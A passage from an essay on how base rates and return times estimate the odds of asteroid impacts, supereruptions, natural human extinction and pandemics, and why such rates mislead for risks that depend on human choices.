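# When natural-hazard base rates mislead for risks that depend on human choices

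## How are the odds of an asteroid impact or a supereruption worked out?

Asteroid impacts and supereruptions, the largest explosive volcanic eruptions, have happened many times, and scientists estimate their odds mainly from how often they have occurred. Published lists of catastrophic risks often set those odds beside figures for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Those figures are worked out very differently. The chance of a nuclear war depends almost entirely on what people think and want, which has no effect on an asteroid's path.

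A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, per unit of time or per opportunity. To calculate one, an analyst has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of AI forecasts, gives the example of a car insurer, which might start with all the drivers in one city and then narrow the class by age or type of car. No choice is ever clearly correct, and in practice the analyst relies on intuition.

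A base rate describes the past. The useful quantity for forecasting is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A process is stationary if its hazard rate stays constant over time and non-stationary if it changes. A risk is endogenous if its probability depends on what the people concerned decide, and exogenous if it does not. Asteroid impacts are almost purely exogenous, at least until someone flies a mission to deflect one. The worst outcome in this literature is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

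### From a return time to the odds for a century

In the simplest model of a natural hazard, the hazard rate is constant at μ events per year. If we divide t years into a large number n of equal slices, the chance of an event in any one slice is about μt/n. The chance of no event in t years is therefore about (1 − μt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−μt) as n grows. So the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−μt). The average wait between events, which geologists call the return time or return period, is 1/μ.

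Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) collected published return times for several hazards in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They list 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across. That makes μ one in 500,000 per year and μt 0.0002 for a century, so the chance of such an impact in the next hundred years is about 1 in 5,000. With numbers this small, dividing the century by the return time gives practically the same answer as the exponential. Asteroids of 5 km or more hit about every 6 million years, or 1 in 60,000 per century. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists link to several mass extinctions, have a return time of 32 million years, or about 1 in 320,000 per century.

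These are the odds of the event. The odds of an existential catastrophe are lower, because most such events would leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite work placing a 1 km impact below the threshold for a global catastrophe, and they put impacts that would seriously disrupt photosynthesis at one in about 15 million years. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, the largest of the past 2 million years, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it. (Our species' long survival also puts a separate ceiling on natural extinction risk as a whole.)

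A return time is an average interval, though it is easy to misread as a timetable. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of at least one event within a single return time is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, so more than a third of such periods pass without one. A long quiet spell also doesn't make an event more likely. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, tested this on 2,550 eruptions and found that the gaps between eruptions of similar size follow the exponential pattern the model predicts. At the global scale, then, no eruption is ever "overdue", because the chance of a colossal one next year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened.

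Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the same formula works even if the rate μ varies, provided that μ is replaced with its average over the period. Computing the odds then requires knowing how the rate will change, not just that it will.

### Counting

The most direct way to estimate a rate is to count the events in a period and divide by the period's length. This only works if the record for that period is complete, and for volcanoes it mostly is not.

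Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used a database of 1,379 eruptions dated to the last 100,000 years. They measured size by magnitude, M, which is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7, so each whole step means ten times the mass. When they plotted the cumulative number of eruptions against time, the curves bent sharply because the database had far more eruptions per century near the present. They attributed this to gaps in the older record, since old deposits erode or lie buried, rather than to a recent increase in volcanism. For each size class, they judged by eye the date since which the record looked complete and discarded everything older. Most of the remaining eruptions date from the last 2,000 years, except those of M7.5 and above, for which they used the full 100,000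 years.

Eruptions of common sizes are easy to count, since one of M4.5 or more happens somewhere in the world about once every five years. But the database records only four eruptions between M7.5 and M8.5 in 100,000 years, and that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one to about ten per 100,000 years. This range doesn't account for eruptions missing from the database. Rougier and colleagues suspect that up to eight more in this class remain undiscovered.

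### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

When large events are too rare to count, researchers estimate their odds from smaller, more common ones. For both eruptions and asteroids, frequency falls with size in a fairly regular way, called the size-frequency relation, so a curve fitted to the well-recorded sizes can be extended to sizes with few or no records. According to rough NASA estimates reported in FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*, a car-sized object reaches the atmosphere about once a year, and one the size of a football field hits the ground about every 2,000 years. An object big enough to threaten civilization comes along once every few million years.

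Astronomers can also count asteroids before they hit. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes the calculation. Astronomers first estimate how often an average near-Earth asteroid would hit the planet, by extrapolating orbital statistics down to the Earth's radius. They then multiply this "per object" frequency by the estimated number of asteroids of a given size or larger. Suppose there are a thousand asteroids wider than 1 km and each has a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Together they would produce one impact every 500,000 years on average. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used a recent population model to make a similar calculation for asteroids of 140 metres and up. They found that such an impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck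 by lightning.

For eruptions the extrapolation is shakier, and the dispute is about physics. Papale sorted eruptions by the Volcanic Explosivity Index, or VEI, a scale from 0 to 8 based largely on erupted volume. From VEI 3 upward, frequency against volume on logarithmic axes forms a straight line, a pattern known as a power law. Papale infers that similar mechanisms drive explosive eruptions of every size, with most of them simply ending small. If so, small eruptions really do carry information about giants. (They carry none about the "average" explosive eruption, because with the slope Papale found there is no stable average. It keeps shifting each time another monster enters the data.)

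Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, concluded that a different mechanism operates above M7. Their model, fitted to eruptions since the end of the last ice age and corrected for missing records, worked well up to M7. Extended past M8, it predicted a maximum eruption size much smaller than that of known eruptions, such as the one that left the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado. If they are right, a curve fitted to smaller eruptions is a poor guide to the largest. Sparks also co-wrote the 2018 study with Rougier, which fits one smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes but acknowledges that this would be inappropriate if the largest have a fundamentally different mechanism. Whether they do is unresolved, and the answer considerably changes the estimated odds.

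### Tracking single objects: 2024 YR4

Astronomers can also find individual asteroids and calculate their paths. Surveys have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%. If these are much like the rest, the odds of an impact in the coming century drop from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The estimate drops because astronomers know more about this particular century, while the long-run rate of impacts stays the same.

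The estimated odds of an impact can change quickly as new observations come in, as they did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), the status page of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid on 27 December 2024. By late January, its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the network issues a notification. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimate then rose to 2.3% and, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.28% after observations from the following night. Before the end of the month, it was 0.004%.

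A chance that climbs for weeks and then collapses can look like a blunder. It is what one should expect. Early observations confine the asteroid's future position only to a long band of possible places, with the Earth somewhere inside it. If the band is forty Earth-widths long and every place in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Better observations shorten the band. If the Earth still lies inside when the band is down to thirty-two widths, the chance has gone up to 3.1%, although nothing has happened except that astronomers know more. Then the band shrinks past the Earth and the chance falls to almost nothing. (The real calculation weights some positions more heavily than others, but the logic is the same.)

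The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon also rose before it fell, going from 0.8% to 1.7% during February 2025 and later reaching 4.3%. By then the asteroid was too faint for any instrument except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) used those observations to rule out a lunar impact as well. It now expects the asteroid to pass the Moon at 21,200 km and sees no significant risk to the Earth for the next century. NASA attributes the change to better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path". No one tried to deflect the asteroid. Barring a deflection mission, it was always going to miss, even when the best available estimate of its chance of hitting the Earth was 3.1%.

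The 3.1% for 2024 YR4 and the 1 in 5,000 for large asteroids are rather different kinds of probability. The 1 in 5,000 is based on how often a whole population of objects hits the Earth, whereas the 3.1% reflected how little anyone yet knew about a single asteroid. In Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*, the planetary scientist Richard Binzel says that objects the size of 2024 YR4, some 40 to 90 metres across, pass harmlessly near the Earth and the Moon a few times a year. He adds that astronomers have only recently begun to notice them.

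### How often do supereruptions happen?

Nobody can track a future eruption in this way, so the odds depend entirely on the estimated rate of eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two return times for eruptions of about 1,000 cubic kilometres, 1.1 million years and 17,000 years. These estimates differ by a factor of about 65, even though the event is purely natural.

The estimates of 17,000 years and 1.1 million years use the same size threshold, so a difference in threshold does not explain the gap. The 17,000 years comes from Rougier and colleagues and covers eruptions of M8 or more, which means at least 1,000 gigatonnes of erupted material. University of Bristol's *Time between world-changing volcanic super-eruptions less than previously thought* describes that as enough to blanket a continent in ash. (At the density Rougier and colleagues assume for magma, 1,000 gigatonnes is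 400 cubic kilometres. It fills roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres only once it has become loose ash and pumice.) The 1.1 million years goes back to a 2004 catalogue, but it lies outside the range of 45,000 to 714,000 years that Rougier and colleagues take from that catalogue.

| Estimate | Return time | Odds per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 catalogue, as listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
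| 2004 catalogue, as read by Rougier and colleagues | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 1 in 450 to 1 in 7,100 |
| Papale, VEI 8 | about 78,000 years | 1 in 780 |
| Rougier and colleagues, M8 and above | 17,000 years (95% interval 5,200 to 48,000) | 1 in 170 (1 in 50 to 1 in 480) |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of reference class and from assumptions about missing records. The 2004 catalogue covered 42 eruptions over 36 million years. Rougier and colleagues argue that erosion and burial must have removed many deposits over so long a span, and every missing eruption makes the return time look longer than it is. The span also includes two "flare-ups", when very large eruptions were unusually frequent, so a single rate may not describe it. Their own 100,000-year window avoids these problems but contains very few events, so they allow for unrecorded eruptions and fit the largest eruptions to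 the same smooth curve as the smaller ones.

Papale's published rate for VEI 8 eruptions, from slightly later in 2018, works out to one every 78,000 years on average, which lies in between. Papale deliberately used the databases without correcting for undiscovered eruptions, and drew on fewer than 30 events from a little over 2 million years. The VEI 8 threshold, which Papale defines as 1,000 cubic kilometres of erupted magma, is also somewhat higher than M8, which would account for part of the difference.

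A later test used Antarctic ice, where some of the sulphur that large eruptions throw into the stratosphere settles. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) counted the sulphate peaks in a core from Dome C on the East Antarctic plateau. They found 678 peaks of the strength they associate with eruptions of about M6.5 or more, or 3.4 per thousand years. Rougier and colleagues had estimated 2.75 from deposits on land, with an interval of 1.6 to 4.3, so the two very different records give consistent rates. The cumulative count also rises in nearly a straight line across two ice ages, with no jump when the ice sheets melted, which is good evidence that the global rate has been close to stationary. For M7, the agreement is less clear than the paper suggests. It reports 0.78 eruptions per thousand years, but its stated count of 75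 in 200,000 years comes to about half that rate, which would fall below Rougier and colleagues' range.

The ice core can't show how often M8 eruptions happen, because sulphate is a poor guide to the size of the largest eruptions. The strongest peak that could belong to Toba is only the sixteenth largest in the core. On present evidence, the estimate of 1.1 million years deserves the least weight, since every known fault in the long record except the flare-ups raises it. The choice between 17,000 and 78,000 years depends mostly on how many eruptions are missing and whether the smooth curve holds.

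The choice of estimate affects priorities. Supereruptions are about half as frequent as impacts by 1 km asteroids if they happen every 1.1 million years on average, but nearly thirty times as frequent if they happen every 17,000 years. In a summary published by the Italian geophysics institute INGV, Papale estimates that a kilometre-sized asteroid impact is at least ten times less likely than a supereruption, and complains that the world spends heavily on asteroid defence but has no plan for a supereruption.

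### What has to hold

Odds of this kind depend on three conditions. The same process must produce both past and future events, its rate must be steady or change in a known way, and it must not respond to people or to the forecast.

For asteroids, all three conditions hold about as well as they ever do. The objects that will arrive over the next million years belong to much the same population as those that arrived over the last million, and they move under the same gravity. Volcanoes meet the conditions less well. If Deligne, Coles and Sparks are right that a separate mechanism operates above M7, the record of small eruptions is not a sound basis for estimating how often supereruptions occur. The flare-ups show that the rate can drift over millions of years, but the ice core suggests that it has been steady for the last 200,000, which is long enough for a forecast about this century. Epidemic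 records are harder to use, because travel, medicine and population size have all changed since most of the recorded outbreaks.

How well a hazard's rate is known is separate from whether the hazard responds to people. Volcanologists can be badly wrong about how often supereruptions happen without making them any more or less likely, because a magma chamber will behave the same whether the published return time is 17,000 years or a million. A forecast of war, however, can affect whether war happens, because a government that hears the odds have risen may stand its forces down or strike first.

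*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says the asteroid method works "only because we're talking about a purely physical system", which is a little too narrow. Car accidents result from human decisions, yet, as the essay acknowledges, insurers estimate them well enough to stay in business. These estimates draw on very many drivers, hardly any of whom know the forecast or would drive differently if they did. By contrast, only a handful of people decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon or release a new AI system, and they watch one another and read the forecasts.

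## What does our species' long survival show about natural extinction risk?

Scientists can't estimate the rate of human extinction by counting past cases, as they can for asteroid impacts and eruptions, because it has never happened. Listing the known natural hazards and guessing how likely each is to kill everyone doesn't help much either, since the list would leave out any hazard nobody has noticed yet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the lifetime of *Homo sapiens* as a zero-event record, a period in which the event of interest has never occurred. If all natural hazards together, known and unknown, gave humans a high chance of dying out each year, humans would probably not have lasted 200,000 years.

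### From survival to an upper bound

Under the constant-rate model used for asteroid impacts, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), where μ is now the extinction rate per year. The fossil record gives this model some support, because in many groups of organisms a species' chance of dying out stays about the same however long it has existed.

We know t and want μ, so we have to use the formula in reverse. The likelihood of a rate is the probability of what actually happened if that rate were the true one. At a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is 99.8%, while at 1 in 14,000 it is about one in a million. The likelihood of the higher rate relative to the lower one is therefore also about one in a million. To find the rate at which the relative likelihood falls to some level L, we set e^(−μt) = L, which gives μ = ln(1/L)/t. For one in a million,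 ln(1/L) is 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 gives 1 in 14,000 per year. For one in ten, it is 2.3, which gives 1 in 87,000 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the first figure as nearly certain and express modest confidence in the second. When they repeat the calculation for longer records, the upper bound falls in proportion to the record's length.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling at one in ten | Ceiling at one in a million |
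|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 per century. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, because a rate of one in a billion also fits the record. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) instead makes a best guess, using the rule of thumb that after n periods without an event, the chance per period is 1/(3n). For 200,000 years, that gives 1 in 600,000 per year.

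The probability that the true rate is below the ceiling depends on prior beliefs as well as relative likelihood, as Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, so a relative likelihood of one in ten does not mean a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was ten times as probable as a negligible one would end up thinking the two equally probable. The ceiling based on a relative likelihood of one in a million is much harder to overturn, since that would take prior odds of a million to one.

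The last row of the table is about the genus *Homo*, which survives as long as any one of its species does. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during those 2 million years. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is therefore an upper bound on the risk of losing the whole genus, and applying it to *Homo sapiens* alone assumes that our species is at least as durable as the genus was.

### Other species and past catastrophes

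If the ceiling for our species were badly wrong, it would probably look odd beside the records of similar animals. It doesn't. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a given species. Other fossil estimates are several times lower. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures fit comfortably under 1 in 87,000. The highest mammal rate is above 1 in 870,000, however, which is another reason to rely on the shorter record. (Our own ancestors may have helped to finish off some of the other hominins, so the hominin record isn't purely natural either.)

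Mass extinctions have happened at a much lower rate than any of these upper limits. There have been five major ones in the last 541 million years, or 18 counting lesser ones, and the count of 18 works out to about one every 30 million years.

The ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year applies only to extinctions, so supereruptions can be more frequent than that. At the shortest published return time, 17,000 years, they would be about five times as frequent, and about a dozen would have happened during our species' lifetime. Humans survived them all. For the extinction risk from supereruptions to stay under the ceiling, each one can have had at most about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

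### Could survivors be misled by their own luck?

However dangerous the world has been, anyone who studies its history will find that their species survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can study the record.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is the best-known statement of the worry. Suppose that a planet has a 50% chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, and that its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 5 of the 50 that do. Only 5 of the 55 planets that are still inhabited have an eruption in their past, so the survivors find a frequency of 1 in 11 when the true chance was 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows with the deadliness of the event and becomes infinite for an event that nobody survives.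 For those events, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They think this bias matters much more when estimates depend on the Earth's own history than when astronomers can look elsewhere. For example, we can judge the chance of a collision with a black hole from what we know of our part of the galaxy, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the Earth having escaped one.

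The upper bound on the human extinction rate depends entirely on our own history, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far observer selection could distort it. Their model already had a random time T, when humans die out, and they added a second, S, when humans become observers able to date fossils and estimate their own extinction rate. Someone exists to make that estimate only if S comes before T, so they recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate conditional on that order. The result depends on how long observers take to appear, and they tried four models of that.

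In the simplest model, observers appear by a single chance step with a constant rate θ. The corrected likelihood is (1 + μ/θ)e^(−μt) − (μ/θ)e^(−(μ+θ)t). If observers tend to appear quickly, this is practically the original e^(−μt). If they appear extremely slowly, it approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt), which is the largest possible distortion. In that extreme case, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 51,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises to 1 in 12,000.

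An example shows why the damage is so limited. Suppose a species typically dies out within 1,000 years but needs a million years, on average, to produce observers. It would nearly always die out first. In the rare cases where it did produce observers, they would appear after about 1,000 years on average, so they would look back on a history of about that length. A history of 200,000 years would still be very unusual in such a world, so finding one is still evidence against a high extinction rate.

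Two of the other models make early observers less likely. In the first, the chance of the step rises over time, as it might with a growing population. In the second, several steps have to happen in sequence, such as language, then writing, then science. A number k sets how steeply the chance rises in the first model and how many steps there are in the second. With k at 3, the worst-case extinction rate is about 1 in 30,000 in the first model and 1 in 9,400 in the second, which is a looser constraint but still a meaningful one. For a 200,000-year history to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, k has to reach 14 in the first model and 16 in the second. At those values, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is below one in a trillion.

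In the fourth model, the most extreme, observers cannot appear until a fixed time τ has passed, and the corrected likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ is 200,000 years and humans have only just become observers, this equals 1 for every value of μ. The long survival record then carries no information about μ and sets no upper bound on it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (They print 1 in 200 million, but the correct figure slightly strengthens their argument.) Anyone who prefers this model has to accept a fluke of that size and also hold that early observers were even less likely. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread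 in Europe and western Asia, so its timing was hardly fixed. Making art is very different from dating fossils, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Why the correction may be unnecessary

Thomas argues that none of these models was needed. In the argument, Jill is a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no extinction risk. She learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and concludes that their extinction rate is low. Her evidence is not subject to a selection effect, because she would still have been there to see it if humans had died out. Jack is a human with the same information. The only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is equally probable whatever the extinction rate. Jack can therefore draw the same conclusion as Jill.

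The same point shows up in the mathematics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and ask only what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and their method discards it. We know that humans became observers at some time before now and that they are still here. The likelihood of all that is F(t) × e^(−μt), where F(t) is the probability that observers appear within t years if the species survives. F(t) doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare one rate with another, and the original ceiling comes back unchanged. This holds even in the fixed-time model. (It does assume that natural dangers neither hurry nor delay the arrival of observers, as the four models also do.)

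Despite the factor of 5.5, the observed frequency of eruptions can be a good guide to the true chance. Suppose that geologists look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which people survived. If the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, the probability of exactly one eruption is 39%. If the chance is 1 in 2, the probability is about 0.5%. People have the same 10% chance of surviving that eruption in both cases, so the lower eruption chance is about 72 times as likely to produce the history the geologists see, and the observed frequency of 1 in 11 is a good guide. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors of a dangerous world will find misleadingly few eruptions. But a dangerous world rarely has survivors, and someone who finds few eruptions in the record is much more likely to live in a world where eruptions are rare.

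Others had made similar arguments before. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, questioned the need for any correction. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through a case with two equally probable kinds of world, where people have a 1% chance of surviving in one kind and a 90% chance in the other. Survivors should put the chance that they live in the dangerous kind at 1.1%. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more broadly that selection effects are an ordinary sampling problem in which observers have no special role.

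Thomas relies on the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know, which he develops in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world conflict with this principle when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome, and he expects his reliance on it to be controversial. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. It also raises the possibility that some sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

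I think most readers who work through the 11 periods will agree that Thomas has the stronger argument, but the ceiling on natural extinction risk doesn't depend on whether he is right. Even with the correction, the ceiling changes by a factor of about three or less, unless early observers were almost impossible.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A more practical objection is that the humans who survived those 200,000 years lived very differently from people today. Baum divides risk into the hazard, which is the source of danger, such as an asteroid; the exposure, which is the population in its way; and the vulnerability, which is how much harm that population is likely to suffer. The word "natural" describes the origin of the hazard, but how many people die also depends on exposure and vulnerability, which depend largely on people.

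Solar storms are the clearest case. One in 1859, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph systems. Published estimates put storms of that size at one every 100 to 500 years, so humans have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. For nearly all of that time the storms did no harm because there was nothing electrical to damage, so our survival is no guide to what one would do to modern power grids and satellites. The economic studies that Baum reviews put the damage as high as trillions of dollars, with recovery taking several years. They don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but nobody has examined that possibility directly, and storms larger than the Carrington event struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994.

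Small hazards can also set off large human responses. One such response, a nuclear war started by mistaking a natural event for an attack, was impossible when all humans were foragers. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning station in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it ahead of an attack. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space exploded or struck and some country's military reacted.

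Modern life has reduced some vulnerabilities too. There are far more people than there once were, they live on every continent, and they have medicine, food stores and telescopes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely on this when they say that their upper bound on natural extinction risk covers risks that have stayed constant or declined. We can't tell which risks those are from the length of the record, so we have to look at each hazard and at how people live now.

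Engineers face the same restriction. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, uses almost the same formula to set a 95% upper bound on the rate of catastrophic failures. By that formula, showing that a habitat has a 99% chance of lasting a century would take about 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophe. According to the paper, combining operating time from habitats of different designs does not give a valid bound. A band of foragers and a city that depends on electricity and imported food are different designs in much the same sense.

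Baum also objects to counting only extinction. A catastrophe could destroy civilisation and leave survivors who never rebuild it, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Our species' survival is weak evidence about this risk, since civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old. Using 10,000 years in the formula gives a ceiling at one in ten of 1 in 4,300 per year. Using 200 years, roughly the age of industrial civilisation, raises it to 1 in 87 per year.

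How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be in the long run. Baum measures that with a weight w, the expected long-term loss from a collapse divided by the expected long-term loss from extinction. If survivors would almost certainly recover, w is close to 0 and the ceiling on extinction risk covers most of the expected long-term loss from natural hazards. If they often would not recover, w could be large, and natural hazards that cause collapse could matter more than the rarer ones that kill everyone. Baum doesn't estimate w, and researchers disagree about how likely survivors would be to recover.

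### What is left of the bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. Their upper bound on the natural background rate is 1 in 14,000 per year at its most cautious and 1 in 870,000 at its most optimistic. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have raised the risk at least 14-fold under the first bound and at least 870-fold under the second. More generally, if today's risk from a natural hazard is more than twice the upper bound, modern conditions account for more than half of it.

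That is correct, and it is useful for testing a claim, because anyone who makes the claim has to explain what raised the risk so much. But it doesn't show that such an increase is impossible. The risk from solar storms could have grown by an enormous factor, since it started at practically zero. The reply also counts the extra risk as human-made, which preserves the claim that natural risk is low but doesn't make anyone safer. A government deciding whether to protect its power grid needs to know the total risk.

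The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Baum accepts that any natural hazard that would kill everyone, whatever they did, must be very rare, even if nobody has discovered it. A few fossils are enough to support this strong conclusion, which a list of known hazards could never establish. The only known hazard of this kind that Baum gives is stellar explosions, with odds of about 1 in 300 million per year. He also shows that the risk from other natural hazards may be higher than the ceiling inferred from our species' survival, but says he has not measured that risk.

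He goes too far in suggesting that it may help to drop the distinction between natural and human-made risks altogether. Past records still show how often solar storms reach Earth, even though the damage now depends on transformers and spare parts.

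## Do past epidemics give the odds of the next great pandemic?

Epidemics fall between asteroid impacts and advanced AI in how much the risk depends on human choices. Enough epidemics have occurred for researchers to plot how their frequency falls with size, as with volcanic eruptions. But the rate depends on how people farm, travel and treat the sick, and a pandemic (an epidemic that spreads across much of the world) could also start with a laboratory accident or an attack.

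*A severe pandemic is not overdue*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists nine influenza pandemics that began between 1729 and 1968, with gaps of 3 to 56 years between them. It treats the pandemics as random events. *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence* compared that assumption with a model in which the chance of a pandemic depends on how long ago the last one was, and the second model did better. However, the dataset is small, and historical accounts conflict about which outbreaks were pandemics, so the analysis used three alternative lists.

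### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a much larger record going back to 1600. To study severity, they used only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because they wanted outbreaks that had run their course without vaccines or effective drugs. They had death tolls for 182 of these. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the remaining 105 they had only the start and end dates.

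They measured an epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world population and by its duration in years. The influenza of 1918 to 1920, with an estimated 32 million deaths, comes to 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Across the whole record, the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i closely follows the curve

0.38 × (1 + 1.40(i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

At high intensities the formula is a power law with exponent 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Putting in 5.7, the intensity of the 1918 influenza, gives about 0.0035, so roughly 1 epidemic in 285 is that intense.

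Converting that into a yearly chance requires the number of epidemics per year, which has varied ninefold since 1600. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the severity curve fixed and recalculated the frequency for each 20-year period. They estimate that the return time of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years at the time and is 400 years today. If 1 in 285 epidemics is that intense, these return times imply about three epidemics a year then and 0.7 a year now. A conventional model with a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods, which is too long for 1918 and too short for today.

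The 400-year figure combines the modern frequency of epidemics with the severity of epidemics before antibiotics. It is the return time of an epidemic that would be as intense as the 1918 influenza if medicine had not improved since 1945.

The paper's headline figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in a lifetime of 100 years, is for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 actually was, on the assumption that lockdowns and other controls prevented most of the deaths. Such an epidemic has an estimated return time of 209 years. For COVID-19's actual intensity, the return time is 59 years, and the same calculation gives an 82% chance.

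*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in a 2025 World Bank volume, gives the most recent large estimate. They consider the historical record too sparse for rare events, so they simulated millions of epidemics in a model of population, travel and medical care, and grouped them into 100,000 possible versions of the next year. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. This doesn't fit well with their own table, which gives a 4.2% annual chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, more than the 6.5 million deaths officially attributed to COVID-19 by the end of 2022. Their simulated tolls include unreported deaths, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

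*Pandemic risk* cites an insurance-industry model that puts the chance of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic at 0.5–1.0% a year. Madhav and colleagues don't give a single figure, but their table puts the chance of about 130 million deaths between 0.3% and 0.5% a year. That toll is equivalent, in today's population, to 32 million deaths in 1918.

| Estimate | As severe as COVID-19 | As severe as 1918 |
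|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | 1.7% a year | 0.25% a year |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 0.3–0.5% |
| *Pandemic risk* | – | 0.5–1.0% |

The figures for 1918 differ by at most a factor of four, compared with a factor of 65 for supereruptions. But the 1918 figures aren't independent, because they all draw on much of the same history.

### Why the average is a poor guide

A small share of pandemics causes most of the deaths, so knowing roughly how often large pandemics happen is not enough to work out how many people they kill in an average year. Madhav and colleagues estimate 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, with 68% of those deaths coming from the 1.4% of simulated events that kill more than 50 million people each. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum analysis of 524 years of historical epidemic deaths as a share of world population, the worst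 14 years account for half the total.

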